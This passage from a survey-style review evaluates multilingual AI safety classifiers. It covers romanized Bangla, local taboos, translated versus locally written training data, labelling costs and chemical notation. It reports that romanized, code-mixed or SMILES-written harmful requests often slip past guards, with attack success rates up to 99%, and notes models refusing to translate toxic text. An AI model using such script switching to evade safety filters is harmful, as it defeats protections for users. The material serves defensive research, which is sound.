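| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

The classifier trained only on Bangla script scored 87.2 on test prompts in that script but 39.4 on the same prompts in Latin letters. The general training of its base model, MuRIL, had included romanized Indian text, but that was evidently not enough without romanized safety examples.

PolyGuard and IndicGuard probably fail on romanized Bangla because their safety training didn't include it. PolyGuard had no Bangla safety data. Bramhecha and colleagues built most of IndicGuard's data by running existing safety prompts through Google Translate, and they describe no romanized examples. Even in Bangla script, IndicGuard's miss rate was only 2.4 points lower than PolyGuard's, and it raised more false alarms. So a guard's safety training seems to carry over to a new language much better in its usual script than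 in Latin letters. Kabir and colleagues did not retrain either guard on romanized Bangla to see whether the gap closes, so the explanation is an inference for these two models.

Tokenizers may add to the problem. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the pieces a language model processes. Common words stay whole, while unfamiliar ones are split into fragments that are harder to connect with a meaning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that its tokenizer uses 2.1 tokens per Bangla word in native script and 3.4 in Latin letters. For Tamil, the number rises from 2.3 to 6.0. These figures are for one tokenizer and a strict transliteration scheme, which differs from the spellings people type.

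Kabir and colleagues, who did not test tokenizers, suspect that ambiguous spelling is the cause. Romanized Bangla has no standard spelling and merges letters that the Bangla alphabet keeps apart, such as several consonants that all become "s".

If fragmented or ambiguous words were the main cause, language models should also understand romanized Bangla much less well. The evidence for that is mixed. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (Habib, Habib and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could explain 53 Bangla slurs. The models were right 89% of the time in Bangla script and 84% in Latin letters, though gpt-oss-120b did better in Latin letters. Winata and colleagues gave 11 models code-mixed questions in Bangla, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu and found no consistent advantage for either script. But in *Script Gap* (2025), models given real patients' messages wrongly marked romanized ones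 as lacking information more often than those in native script.

Missing safety examples therefore look like the larger cause of the guards' failures. This is not certain, because the guards are smaller than many of the models in these comprehension tests and may be worse at reading romanized text.

### The classifier trained on all three versions

The last column of the training table shows Kabir and colleagues' own guard, also called BanglaShield. It has 237 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Gemma 4 31B. Its miss rate was 0.7% for Bangla script, 1.0% for code-mixed text and 0.4% for romanized text. The other guards missed 30% to 63%, but a good part of that difference comes from the design of the test.

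BanglaShield was trained on the same six sources that supply the test items, so it could learn how each source's categories map to labels. On Bangla-script items from XSafety, the source with the "mental health" category, it chose the right label 92% of the time. The six language models, which had to infer what the labels meant, averaged 18%.

The harmless prompts are a bigger weakness. More than four fifths of them are reworded reviews, and the researchers used a small set of templates to reword them, which makes them easy to recognize. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for BanglaShield, but one can estimate it from the F1 score for the "safe" label:

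F1 for "safe" = 2 × cleared / (2 × cleared + missed + false alarms)

In Bangla script this score is 98.1%, and the miss rate of 0.7% means about 9 misses. Together, these figures imply roughly 17 false alarms among the 698 harmless prompts, or 2.5%. BanglaShield labelled every reworded review correctly, so all 17 must come from the other 122 harmless prompts, a false-alarm rate of about 14%. For romanized text, the same calculation gives about 24 false alarms, or 20% of those 122 prompts. The sample is small, but it suggests that BanglaShield would block far too many ordinary questions if an operator used it unmodified.

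The romanized text is also too uniform because one model wrote all of it, for both training and testing. BanglaShield has therefore learned that model's spellings. People spell the same Bangla word in several ways, and the BanglaShield test cannot measure how well the classifier handles this variation. Machine romanization can still read naturally. In the study by Winata and colleagues, native speakers rated the best mixed Bangla and English text at about 4.5 out of 5 in either script.

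In *BanglaVeilGuard*, Hassan and Hossain (2026) trained another small classifier on six written forms of Bangla, including dialect and irregular spelling. It relies mostly on short sequences of letters and words, and it missed 11.5% of the unsafe prompts in a test set of 354. Its main weakness was blocking harmless prompts written in dialect or with irregular spelling. Their romanized text was also generated automatically from fixed rules.

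### Urdu and other languages

*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) reports evidence of the opposite pattern in Urdu. Five language models labeled social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then translated the posts into English and labeled them again. Between 15.9% and 31.6% of the labels changed, depending on the model. For every model, labels changed least often on romanized posts and on posts that mixed romanized Urdu with English. The researchers suggest this is because Urdu in Latin letters shares more words and tokens with English.

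However, the study did not compare the same posts in each form. The romanized and mixed posts came from different datasets, each with fewer than 1,000 posts, and the mixed dataset was built to study emotion rather than hate. If the mixed posts are easier to classify, their labels will be more stable in any script. Stable labels can also be wrong, since a model that misses an insult both in an Urdu post and in its own translation of that post counts as consistent. Kara-Isitt and colleagues seem right to call the pattern suggestive rather than conclusive. BanglaShield is stronger evidence because it is a paired test, though it covers only Bangla.

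*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) compared written forms in 18 languages, not including Bangla. It measured attack success rates on three small open assistants without a classifier, so its results are only indirect evidence about classifiers. In several languages with a non-Latin script, romanized requests succeeded far more often than ordinary translations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate for Hindi was 15% in native script and 99% in Latin letters. On Qwen 2.5 7B, however, romanized Russian succeeded less often than English. Code-mixed requests had moderate to high success rates in both widely used and low-resource languages. Those requests were mostly in English, but the code-mixed prompts in BanglaShield are mostly Bangla, so the two results are hard to compare.

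The rates near 100% probably overstate the harm. Ifebi and colleagues counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success if it passed basic checks of language and length, so a fluent answer to a misread question would count. Some of the results are also hard to believe. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so romanizing it should change little apart from the accents, yet the success rate on Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 75% to zero. The paper does not explain that drop, which makes its other figures for romanized text harder to trust.

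## Local harms that translated data misses

Most multilingual safety data, including PolyGuard's benchmark, begins as English text, but some harms have no English original to translate. In South Korea, swindlers have built frauds around *jeonse*, the large lump-sum deposit that many tenants pay their landlord. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *XL-SafetyBench* that translating generic English prompts would not uncover this fraud. They also collected taboos, such as writing someone's name in red ink in South Korea or throwing away bread in Türkiye, and acts that only some countries punish, such as insulting the monarch. A classifier trained on translated English data has no examples of any of these, or of local ethnic slurs and coded political terms.

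Developers can get non-English safety data in three main ways. They can translate English items directly. They can adapt the items before translating them, keeping the intent but replacing names, places and customs with local ones. Or they can have new items written locally, based on what people in a country say is harmful there.

### Adapting English data to a culture

*CultureGuard*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes an automatic way to adapt an English safety dataset to eight other languages. A language model first separates texts that depend on a particular culture from generic ones, such as a question about robbing a house. A second model rewrites the cultural texts, still in English, for the target country. For India, it might turn a request for jokes about Jews into a request for jokes about Sardars, a term for Sikh men. Four models then classify each rewritten text as safe or unsafe,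 and the pipeline keeps it only if the majority label matches the original text's label. Google Translate translates the generic texts and the rewritten ones that were kept.

The vote helps keep the labels accurate, but it also discards the cases that matter most here, which are remarks that were harmless in English but become offensive in the new setting. If the voters notice the change, the labels no longer match and the text is discarded. If they don't, the text stays in the training data labelled as safe. The method can therefore adapt a familiar harm to a local setting, but it is badly suited to finding a new one. The paper acknowledges that its fixed list of harms may miss culture-specific categories, and that the rewriting model sometimes changed the text only superficially or not at all.

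NVIDIA's researchers trained versions of the guard with and without each step. The table gives average F1 scores across eight tests in nine languages.

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| English only (an earlier NVIDIA guard) | 64.2 |
| Translated | 81.7 |
| Adapted and translated | 82.8 |
| The same, plus generated examples of disguised harmful requests | 83.1 |
| The same, plus stricter quality filtering | 84.2 |

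Plain translation accounts for 17.5 points, most of the improvement. Adaptation adds 1.1 points, about as much as the quality filtering. Most of that gain comes from two tests that consist of translated English prompts, the prompts in PolyGuard's benchmark (up 4.0) and XSafety (up 3.0). Adaptation added 1.1 points on Aya Red-teaming, for which people wrote harmful prompts directly in each language. The score fell by 0.5 points on RTP-LX, which human annotators labelled for culturally specific toxicity.

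We would expect the opposite pattern if adaptation had taught the guard about local harms. The vote may instead have brought the training labels closer to PolyGuard's own, since PolyGuard was one of the four voting models. The ablation is decent evidence that multilingual data helps a great deal, but weak evidence that cultural adaptation adds anything.

### Prompts from seven Southeast Asian countries

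SEA-SafeguardBench makes it possible to compare translated items with local ones. It has 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses, and native speakers wrote or approved all of them. Tasawong and colleagues built it in three parts:

- **Translated:** 4,800 prompts with responses, from three English safety datasets.
- **Locally written:** 6,020 prompts on 1,338 cultural topics. For each topic, native speakers wrote a safe and a harmful prompt, in English and in their own language.
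- **Taboos:** 3,010 prompts with responses about things one should not do in a given country. The researchers collected the taboos from annotators and the internet, turned them into English requests with templates, and had professionals translate these. Four annotators then labelled each item.

The scores below are for prompts. Each is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes a classifier's precision across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 100, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the percentage of items that are unsafe. "Local" is the average for the seven Southeast Asian languages.

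| System | Translated, English | Translated, local | Locally written, English | Locally written, local | Taboos, English | Taboos, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 56.7 | 47.4 |
| PolyGuard (Ministral 8B) | 93.0 | 88.3 | 98.2 | 95.4 | 53.3 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 95.3 | 55.0 | 45.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 | 95.3 | 86.4 | 45.5 | 40.3 |
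| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3 | 87.5 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 65.8 | 65.3 |

Every system scored higher on the locally written prompts than on the translated ones. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that local names and festivals do little to worsen performance when the intent is clear. For example, a request to help someone commit fraud at a Thai festival is still clearly about fraud.

Averaged over all systems, scores for taboos are 36 points lower than for the translated part, in both English and the local languages. Tasawong and colleagues interpret this gap as a lack of cultural knowledge, but the comparison exaggerates the problem because this measure, like F1, depends on the share of harmful prompts. About 58% of the translated prompts are harmful, compared with 22% of the taboo prompts, so random guessing would also score 36 points lower on the taboos. A classifier that catches 80% of harmful prompts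 and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones would have a precision of 92% on the translated part and about 70% on the taboos.

The responses allow a fairer comparison because similar shares are unsafe (42% and about 38%). Scores still fall by 21 points on average, so the gap is probably real. But annotators had labelled about 85% of the "unsafe" taboo responses "sensitive", meaning that the responses might upset some people or that the annotators could not agree. The researchers counted sensitive responses as harmful and sensitive prompts as safe. The response test therefore mostly measures whether a filter blocks text that local people disagree about.

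A classifier with a good ranking score can also miss many harmful prompts at the threshold an operator would use. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 48.7 on the English versions of the locally written Thai prompts. Since half of those prompts are harmful, it must have missed between 36% and 68% of the harmful ones. One of the harmful prompts was a request for a post claiming that sky lanterns don't disturb flights, a claim the Thai annotators considered dangerous.

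Telling a model to consider local norms is the easiest remedy, but it worked for only one of three models. On taboo prompts in local languages, the instruction raised the score of Gemma-SEA-LION, a model trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text, by 7.3 points, but lowered Llama 3.3's by 2.7 and GPT-4o's by 1.5. Even a model that knows a taboo may fail to apply it. Choi and colleagues tested ten large assistants (not classifiers) on local sensitivities in ten countries. The assistants recognized 83.2% of them when the user asked a short question about the act itself, but only 49.9% when the same act was a detail in a larger task. Most of the 27 models built for a particular country recognized fewer than 15% in the larger tasks, so training on the local language is evidently not enough either.

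*SEA-Guard*, from the same team as the benchmark, trains guards on data generated for the region rather than adapted from English. Starting from 53 kinds of local topic, a regional language model writes prompts for a given country, speaker and language. Native speakers reviewed samples and judged about 80% good and 8% both badly written and wrongly labelled. On taboo prompts in local languages, the largest guard scored 61.7, compared with 47.6 for Qwen3Guard and 41.1 for PolyGuard.

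This is better evidence for local data than NVIDIA's ablation, though the guards also differ in their base models, and the same team made the test. Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model with no safety fine-tuning, scored slightly higher on these prompts (65.3) but lower on responses (63.9 against 73.2). In preliminary experiments, adding general safety data made the SEA-Guard models worse on cultural content, so developers may have to trade one kind of coverage for the other.

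### Written rules in ten African languages

An operator can give a guard the local rules in writing instead of relying on what it has learned. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works for African languages. It starts from questions that 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda wrote to expose unsafe behaviour in AI systems. The experts included health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, and Google's Amplify Initiative had collected their questions.

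For each question, GPT-5, rather than the experts, wrote a policy of five to eight rules on how an assistant should respond in that country. Two other models then wrote one conversation in which the assistant follows the policy and another in which it breaks at least one rule. The guard's task is to tell the two conversations apart. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and the researchers discarded pairs with a low automatic quality score. They set the cut-off by having one native speaker check 20 pairs in each of four languages.

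Abdullahi and colleagues compared three conditions: everything in English, only the conversation in an African language, and both the conversation and the policy in an African language. They did not test a translated policy with an English conversation. The table gives F1 scores for eight of the 15 models.

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
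|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 98.6 | 80.9 | 73.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

The best models score 97 to 99 in English. The top four lose 11 to 18 points when the conversation is translated, and another 3 to 11 when the policy is translated too. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard loses 30 points at that second step, which the researchers attribute to safety training that fits English too closely. But the general model it is based on also loses 16, so something else is probably involved.

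The scores at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret. Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard were built to apply their own fixed categories, and an assistant can break one of GPT-5's rules without saying anything those categories cover. By design, about half the conversations break a rule, so a filter that flagged every conversation would score about 67. CultureGuard scores no higher than that when everything is in an African language.

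The English column is the most relevant to local harms. Its conversations and rules also concern African countries, yet several models make almost no mistakes, so a capable model can evidently apply a local rule when given that rule in English. The conversations may be easy, since models wrote them to follow or break explicit rules, but the large drops outside English come from language rather than missing cultural knowledge. Errors in English were only slightly more common on politics and government (6.5%) than on education (5.3%).

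Poor translation explains some of the remaining loss. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit that covers Hausa and Swahili, warns that even careful translation pipelines can fall below their own quality threshold on policy documents in a lower-resource language. Before filtering, UbuntuGuard's translated policies averaged 93 out of 100 for quality in Swahili, but 66 in Hausa and 43 in Igbo, both below the cut-off of 70. Filtering removed the worst pairs but left only 98 test items in Igbo and 39 in Nyanja, too few to rank languages reliably. The audit recommends paying native speakers to write new data, especially on self-harm and sexual content.

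### When local norms restrict legitimate speech

A serious objection is that local standards conflict, and a filter that enforces them faithfully may suppress speech that people have a right to. For example, SEA-SafeguardBench's annotators labelled as harmful a request for a blog post telling people in Myanmar that criticizing Buddhism is acceptable. They did the same with a request to mock a Bangkok museum as creepy and not worth visiting. A filter that allowed both requests would score lower on the benchmark.

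Annotators disagreed about criticism of the Thai royal family. Tasawong and colleagues note that insulting the royal family has legal consequences in Thailand, while criticizing it is legal but seems inappropriate to some people. In their labelling guide, one example of a "sensitive" request is for a letter to the king that criticizes the government. Under the scoring rules, a filter should let that request through but keep the finished letter from the user if annotators also found the letter sensitive.

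It also matters whose judgment is taken to represent a country. The benchmark's 50 annotators were all students at leading universities. Abdullahi and colleagues argue that letting operators supply the policies would give regions some sovereignty over what counts as acceptable, but in their test an American company's model wrote the policies. In practice, the operator or a government would choose the rules, and either might want to silence a minority.

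The objection is strong for taboos, religion and politics, but weak for many other local harms. Hardly anyone defends deposit fraud, and a guard that recognizes it doesn't restrict legitimate speech. Developers could cover local scams, threats and incitement by default and treat contested norms differently. Understanding local speech can also prevent wrongful blocking, for example of Singlish exaggerations that filters misclassify as suicidal intent.

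For contested content, a warning is often better than a block. Tasawong and colleagues compared the two with Llama Guard 3 as the filter and Gemma 3 27B as the assistant. Blocking flagged prompts raised the share of safe responses from 91.5% to 96.8%, but cut the share of prompts that got a real answer from 79.2% to 61.8%. When flagged prompts were passed on with a note urging caution, 94.7% of responses were safe and 69.3% of prompts got an answer. The warnings recovered less than half of the lost answers, and they depend on the filter detecting doubtful cases. The three models whose scores the researchers examined mostly rated sensitive items as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

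## What it costs to cover more languages

Few developers can pay native speakers to write and check safety data in a hundred languages. The usual shortcut is to translate English training data into a few languages and rely on the model to apply what it learned to the rest. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) used this approach to train a classifier on 13 languages, and they offer it for 100.

### How CREST picks its training languages

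CREST is built on XLM-R, an encoder pre-trained on unlabelled text in 100 languages. An encoder turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), and related languages tend to end up with similar vectors. Bansal and Mishra, who work at the company Repello AI, used this to sort the languages into groups:

1. They translated one set of prompts, MultiJail, into all 100 languages.
2. XLM-R produced a vector for each token, and they averaged these into one vector per sentence.
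3. They averaged the sentence vectors of each language, which left 100 points, one per language.
4. An algorithm called k-means sorted the points into eight clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest of eight centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
5. From each cluster they picked one to three languages with plenty of data: Spanish; English and German; Russian, Czech and Finnish; Hindi and Tamil; Chinese and Vietnamese; Arabic; Swahili; Filipino.

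They then translated about 30,000 English prompts from the human-labeled safety dataset Aegis 2.0 into the other 12 languages. They fine-tuned XLM-R on all 13 versions to label a prompt safe or unsafe. The larger of their two models has 560 million parameters, which is small for a guard model.

Most of the clusters look sensible. Galician is grouped with Spanish, and Marathi with Hindi. But Malay is in the Chinese cluster, while Indonesian, its very close relative, is in the Filipino one. The paper also explains its choice of eight clusters poorly. It cites "maximal inertia", but inertia measures how far points lie from their cluster centres, so a good grouping keeps it low.

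The clusters give some indication of how well training transfers between languages. A model trained only on Hindi averaged an F1 of 86.3 on six languages from the Indic cluster, against 82.7 for one trained only on Chinese. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese model led by less, 85.8 to 85.1. Bansal and Mishra do not compare their 13 languages with 13 picked at random, so we can't tell how much the clustering adds beyond training on a varied mix.

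### Trained and untrained languages

CREST does about as well in languages it never trained on as in those it did. The larger model averaged 85.7 in German and 85.6 in Spanish, both in its training data, and 86.1 in French and Italian, which it had not trained on. It averaged 84.8 across 11 low-resource languages outside its training data, compared with 86.3 in English.

Four of the six tests behind these averages contain only unsafe prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100 on them. The table separates these four from the two tests that also include harmless prompts.

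| Language | All six tests | Four tests, unsafe prompts only | Two tests with harmless prompts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (trained) | 86.3 | 88.7 | 81.7 |
| Galician | 86.1 | 88.7 | 80.8 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 90.2 | 78.5 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 85.9 | 76.2 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 88.4 | 74.9 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 90.0 | 74.2 |
| Mean of all 11 untrained | 84.8 | 88.4 | 77.5 |

In languages the model wasn't trained on, scores barely drop on the tests that contain only unsafe text. On the two tests that also include harmless text, they drop by about four points on average and by more than seven in Thai. The model catches slightly more harm in Thai than in English but is worse at telling it from harmless text, much like Llama Guard 4 in Tamil. On one of these two mixed tests, where half the prompts are harmful, it scored 68.6 in Thai, compared with the 66.7 it would get by flagging every prompt.

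The same problem affects the paper's evidence that more languages help. A model trained on both Hindi and Chinese beat the better single-language model by about 1.4 points in each cluster. But all of that gain came from the unsafe-only tests, and the combined model scored lower on both mixed tests. Adding the second language seems to have made the model more likely to flag text rather than more accurate.

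Every non-English version of these six tests is a machine translation, as is the non-English training data, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the classifiers handle what people write in Hausa or Pashto. Cultural Kaleidoscope contains only harmful questions about local cultures, so the larger CREST model's F1 of 56.8 means it missed 60% of them. The smaller model missed 47%, and PolyGuard missed 39%.

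*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls the transfer of safety between languages unreliable, especially for low-resource languages and those with complex word forms. CREST is decent evidence that a small model can recognize a translated generic request in a language it was not trained on, with some increase in false alarms, but it doesn't refute the survey's claim.

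### Larger, smaller and hand-checked training sets

Other teams have spent their effort quite differently.

| Training set | Texts | Languages | Source of the text | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREST | about 30,000 in each language | 13 | English prompts, translated | People, in English |
| PolyGuardMix | 1.91 million | 17 | 1.47 million from an English dataset and its translations, 0.43 million real conversations | Mostly models |
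| PL-Guard | 6,487 | Polish | Questions and replies written by models | People correcting Llama Guard's labels |
| LionGuard 2 | 26,207 | Singlish and English | Mostly Singaporean forum comments | Three models that had to agree |

Kumar and colleagues kept down the cost of building PolyGuardMix, the training set for PolyGuard, by using open translation models, but they needed more than one. TowerInstruct was better than NLLB at translating prompts into Chinese, but it doesn't support Hindi, and a judge model rated 1,691 of its 1,725 Hindi translations as bad, compared with 69 of NLLB's. The team stopped at 17 languages because they lacked good enough translation models for low-resource ones.

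PolyGuard gained little from a larger training set. Its Qwen version averaged 74.6 on outside multilingual tests when trained only on the translated data. It got the same score when trained only on the real conversations, which had less than a third as many examples, and 74.9 when trained on both. Removing badly translated items made one PolyGuard model worse and another better.

In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) put their effort into human annotation. They used Llama Guard to propose a label for each of more than 7,000 Polish texts, and annotators corrected the labels. Three annotators independently labelled the first 100 texts and agreed closely (0.92 out of 1), so one person labelled each of the rest. The researchers kept 900 texts for testing, trained several models on the others, and then added translated data in two steps. The scores below are F1 averaged over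 the safe and unsafe classes, which doesn't reward flagging everything. HerBERT is a small Polish language model.

| Training data | HerBERT, Polish test | HerBERT, same test with typing errors | HerBERT, translated English test | Llama Guard 3, Polish test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,487 hand-checked texts | 92.7 | 91.3 | 67.8 | 88.9 |
| plus 8,029 translated | 93.1 | 90.1 | 78.5 | 88.6 |
| plus 135,497 from PolyGuardMix | 93.5 | 87.9 | 82.8 | 93.8 |

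Training HerBERT on 23 times as much data raised its score on the Polish test by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance with 900 items, and made it worse on misspelled text. The extra data helped a lot on the translated test, but those items come from the same English dataset as the added training texts. Llama Guard gained about five points, nearly all from the last and largest addition. So returns diminish quickly when the new data resembles what the model was already trained on, and less when the data covers a new kind of text or the model is larger.

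PolyGuard scored 92.4 on the Polish test without training on any of the hand-checked texts, so bulk translation and careful annotation seem to give similar results for generic harms in a well-supported language like Polish. HerBERT takes far less compute to run, but it works only in Polish. When trained on the hand-checked texts alone, it scored 77.9 or lower on the English version of the test.

Singapore's GovTech had less to gain from translation. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that uses an OpenAI model to turn each text into a vector. The team trains only a small network on top, with 0.85 million parameters, which takes 60 seconds on an ordinary processor. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 for the same job took 16 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. The fine-tuned model scored 0.8 points lower than LionGuard 2 on the team's own test but 4 points higher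 on the Singlish part of RabakBench.

The classifier's performance depended mainly on its training text. It averaged 80.3 when trained on local comments alone, 45.3 on public English datasets alone, and 81.5 on both. On RabakBench it scored 88.1 in Singlish and 66.6 in Tamil. The Singlish score is the highest of the systems compared, but flagging everything would score 86.7. The team that built the classifier also built the benchmark, using the same categories and the same three labelling models.

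The team also tried adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments to the training data, but the Tamil score dropped to 23.1, compared with 50.9 for a model trained only on Singlish comments. NVIDIA's researchers, however, got most of CultureGuard's improvement from plain translation. Translation probably worked better for them because they translated mainly standard English, while the Singaporean comments are full of slang and insults.

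### Translations that soften the harm

Translation softened some of RabakBench's Tamil items. Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) give two general causes in *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, which describes the translation work in more detail. Safety training leads language models to clean up offensive text, and translation systems have few parallel texts (the same content in both languages) to learn slang from. The team's Tamil raters complained that some translations had the right meaning but sounded flat, with softened insults and polite forms where the original was rude. A classifier trained on such sentences labelled "unsafe" learns to flag polite Tamil.

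Automatic checks can miss this. In back-translation, a common check, a model translates the text back and software compares the result with the original. GPT-4o mini scored highest on Tamil by this measure, with a similarity of 80.5, against 80.1 for Malay and 77.1 for Chinese, but human raters gave its Tamil by far the lowest marks. The two measurements used different samples, but the contradiction is not surprising, because a polite version of an insult can translate back into a sentence with much the same meaning as the original.

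Another option is to run a toxicity classifier on both the original and the translation and compare the scores. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, does this after correcting for the classifier's bias in each language, and flags fewer than 1.5% of translations. However, it tests whether translation adds toxicity to harmless sentences. The same comparison could detect toxicity lost in translation, but only with a classifier that already works in the target language, which is usually what the developer is trying to build.

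Producing reliable translations often still takes human work. For the XSafety benchmark, professionals proofread machine translations twice, after which more than 99% of a random 10% sample passed inspection, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026). *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that cross-lingual transfer works well for Luxembourgish, but only with reliable parallel texts, which often take human guidance to produce.

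### An estimate for 13 and for 100 languages

Suppose a developer starts with 30,000 English prompts, as Bansal and Mishra did. If a prompt has 100 tokens and its translation 200, since many scripts need more tokens per word, then:

- 13 languages: 30,000 prompts × 300 tokens × 12 translations = 108 million tokens
- 100 languages: 30,000 prompts × 300 tokens × 99 translations = 891 million tokens

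The table uses an assumed price of $10 per million tokens because token prices vary widely between models. For human work, it uses the $12 an hour that Kumar and colleagues paid their annotators. At an assumed two minutes per judgement, each judgement costs 40 cents.

| Item | Basis, per added language | 13 languages | 100 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 30,000 prompts | $1,080 | $8,910 |
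| Spot check by native speakers | 50 items, three people each, as for PolyGuardMix | $720 | $5,940 |
| Test set checked by native speakers | 400 items, three people each | $5,760 | $47,520 |
| Labelling local content | 7,387 texts, as for PL-Guard | $36,400 | $300,400 |
| One training run | Llama Guard's 16 hours, scaled up, at an assumed $3 an hour | $600 | $4,650 |

Sabadin and colleagues estimate that detecting a ten-point weakness in both misses and false alarms requires 400 test items. Detecting a five-point weakness would require four times as many.

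Labelling local content is the largest cost, at about four fifths of the total in both columns. The token price hardly affects this conclusion, because translation would have to cost about $340 per million tokens to match the cost of labelling. Translating long conversations instead of short prompts, or a dataset as large as PolyGuard's, would cost several times more, but probably still less than the human work.

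Language models could do most of the labelling, as they did for LionGuard 2. If three models each read 1,500 tokens per text, including the instructions, the cost per language drops from about $3,000 to $330. The largest cost is then the test set, which still needs human labellers. But models are least reliable as labellers in the languages that lack data. Native speakers of those languages may also be hard to recruit at any price, and the estimate excludes the work of finding authentic local text.

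On these figures, CREST's method saves about $8,000 in translation and $4,000 in computing by training on 13 languages and relying on transfer for the other 87. That is a small part of the total cost, because the developer still needs native speakers in all 87 languages to check whether the transfer worked.

Changing the policy brings back some of these costs. If an operator decides to allow questions about recreational drugs that it used to block, someone has to correct the English labels for the translated prompts, then copy them to every language, with no new translation. The local texts have no English original, so people have to review the affected ones in each language, along with the test items. If the change affects a tenth of the texts, the work costs about $4,200 for 13 languages and $35,000 for 100, plus a training run. A guard that takes its policy as written text doesn't need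 retraining, but it still needs the new tests.

### Translating every message into English

An operator could instead translate each message into English and filter it with one good English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, compares this with classifying the original text. It tests both methods in 17 languages on comments that people wrote and labelled, and measures how often a toxic comment gets a higher score than a harmless one.

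Translating text into English before classifying it did better than classifying it directly in 13 of 16 languages when no available classifier had been trained on similar data. When one had, translation did better in only three of seven. The comparison somewhat favours translation, because it uses the best of many pairings of translator and English classifier, while most languages have few direct classifiers. But translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when the same multilingual classifier was used on both the translated and the original text. The direct classifiers were small, older models, so the result may not hold against a guard model such as Qwen3Guard.

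Translation helps least in low-resource languages, where operators need it most. Its advantage grew with the amount of web text in a language and the quality of the translations, so it was larger for Spanish or German than for Amharic or Kannada. Language models also sometimes refused to translate toxic comments. Fine-tuning a model on translation reduced the refusals but could make detection worse in low-resource languages. Without a rule for handling refusals, an operator may lose the messages it most wants to check.

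Translation also adds delay, since the classifier can't start on a passage until the translator has finished it. A translator that writes 100 tokens a second would delay a 200-token message by two seconds. Replies are harder to handle, because a system that checks them as the assistant writes would have to translate unfinished sentences repeatedly.

The service also has to pay to translate every message. At the prices assumed above, translating a million non-English messages a day would cost $3,000 a day. After three days, the service would have spent more than the cost of translating the whole training set into 99 languages. A small open translation model would be much cheaper, but probably worse at the languages where classifiers are weak.

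Translation also loses local meaning, which is harder to fix. When it softens an insult in live traffic, the classifier misses it, while the same error in training data spoils only one example among thousands. Translation into English also changed many of the labels in Kara-Isitt and colleagues' Urdu study. For a language with good translation and no labelled data, filtering in English is a reasonable stopgap, mainly for generic requests. It is poor at catching slurs, taboos or coded political terms, which an English classifier may not recognize even in a perfect translation.

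## Harmful requests in chemical notation and code

Translating messages into English doesn't help a classifier read chemical formulas, which are the same in every language. A chemical can also have several names. Aspirin is also called acetylsalicylic acid and, under the systematic naming rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid. Chemistry software often stores it as CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's atoms and bonds as one line of text. The same molecule can be written several ways in SMILES because the writer can start from any atom, so ethanol is both CCO and OCC.

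A safety classifier trained on ordinary sentences has probably seen the common names of notorious substances many times but their SMILES strings hardly ever. This is only dangerous if the assistant behind it can read the strings. In *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026) gave 21 model configurations 1,010 questions about smell, once with compound names and once with SMILES. Accuracy was about 7 points higher with names. The small gap doesn't show that the models read SMILES well, because about half the questions have only two possible answers, and a model that couldn't read SMILES at all would still get many right. An older test they cite is more informative because it asked models to interpret SMILES strings directly. Reasoning models scored 50 to 57%, and other models scored 3 to 7%. Assistants have evidently become much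 better at reading SMILES, which makes a classifier's inability to recognize it more serious than it used to be.

### ChemSafetyBench

Han, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ChemSafetyBench*, tested early on whether a change of name weakens an assistant's caution. They collected about 1,700 substances, mostly from official lists of controlled or hazardous chemicals, and inserted them into some 500 question templates to make more than 30,000 prompts. There were three tasks:

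- **Property:** a yes-or-no question about whether a substance has a certain hazard.
- **Usage:** a yes-or-no question about precautions for handling it.
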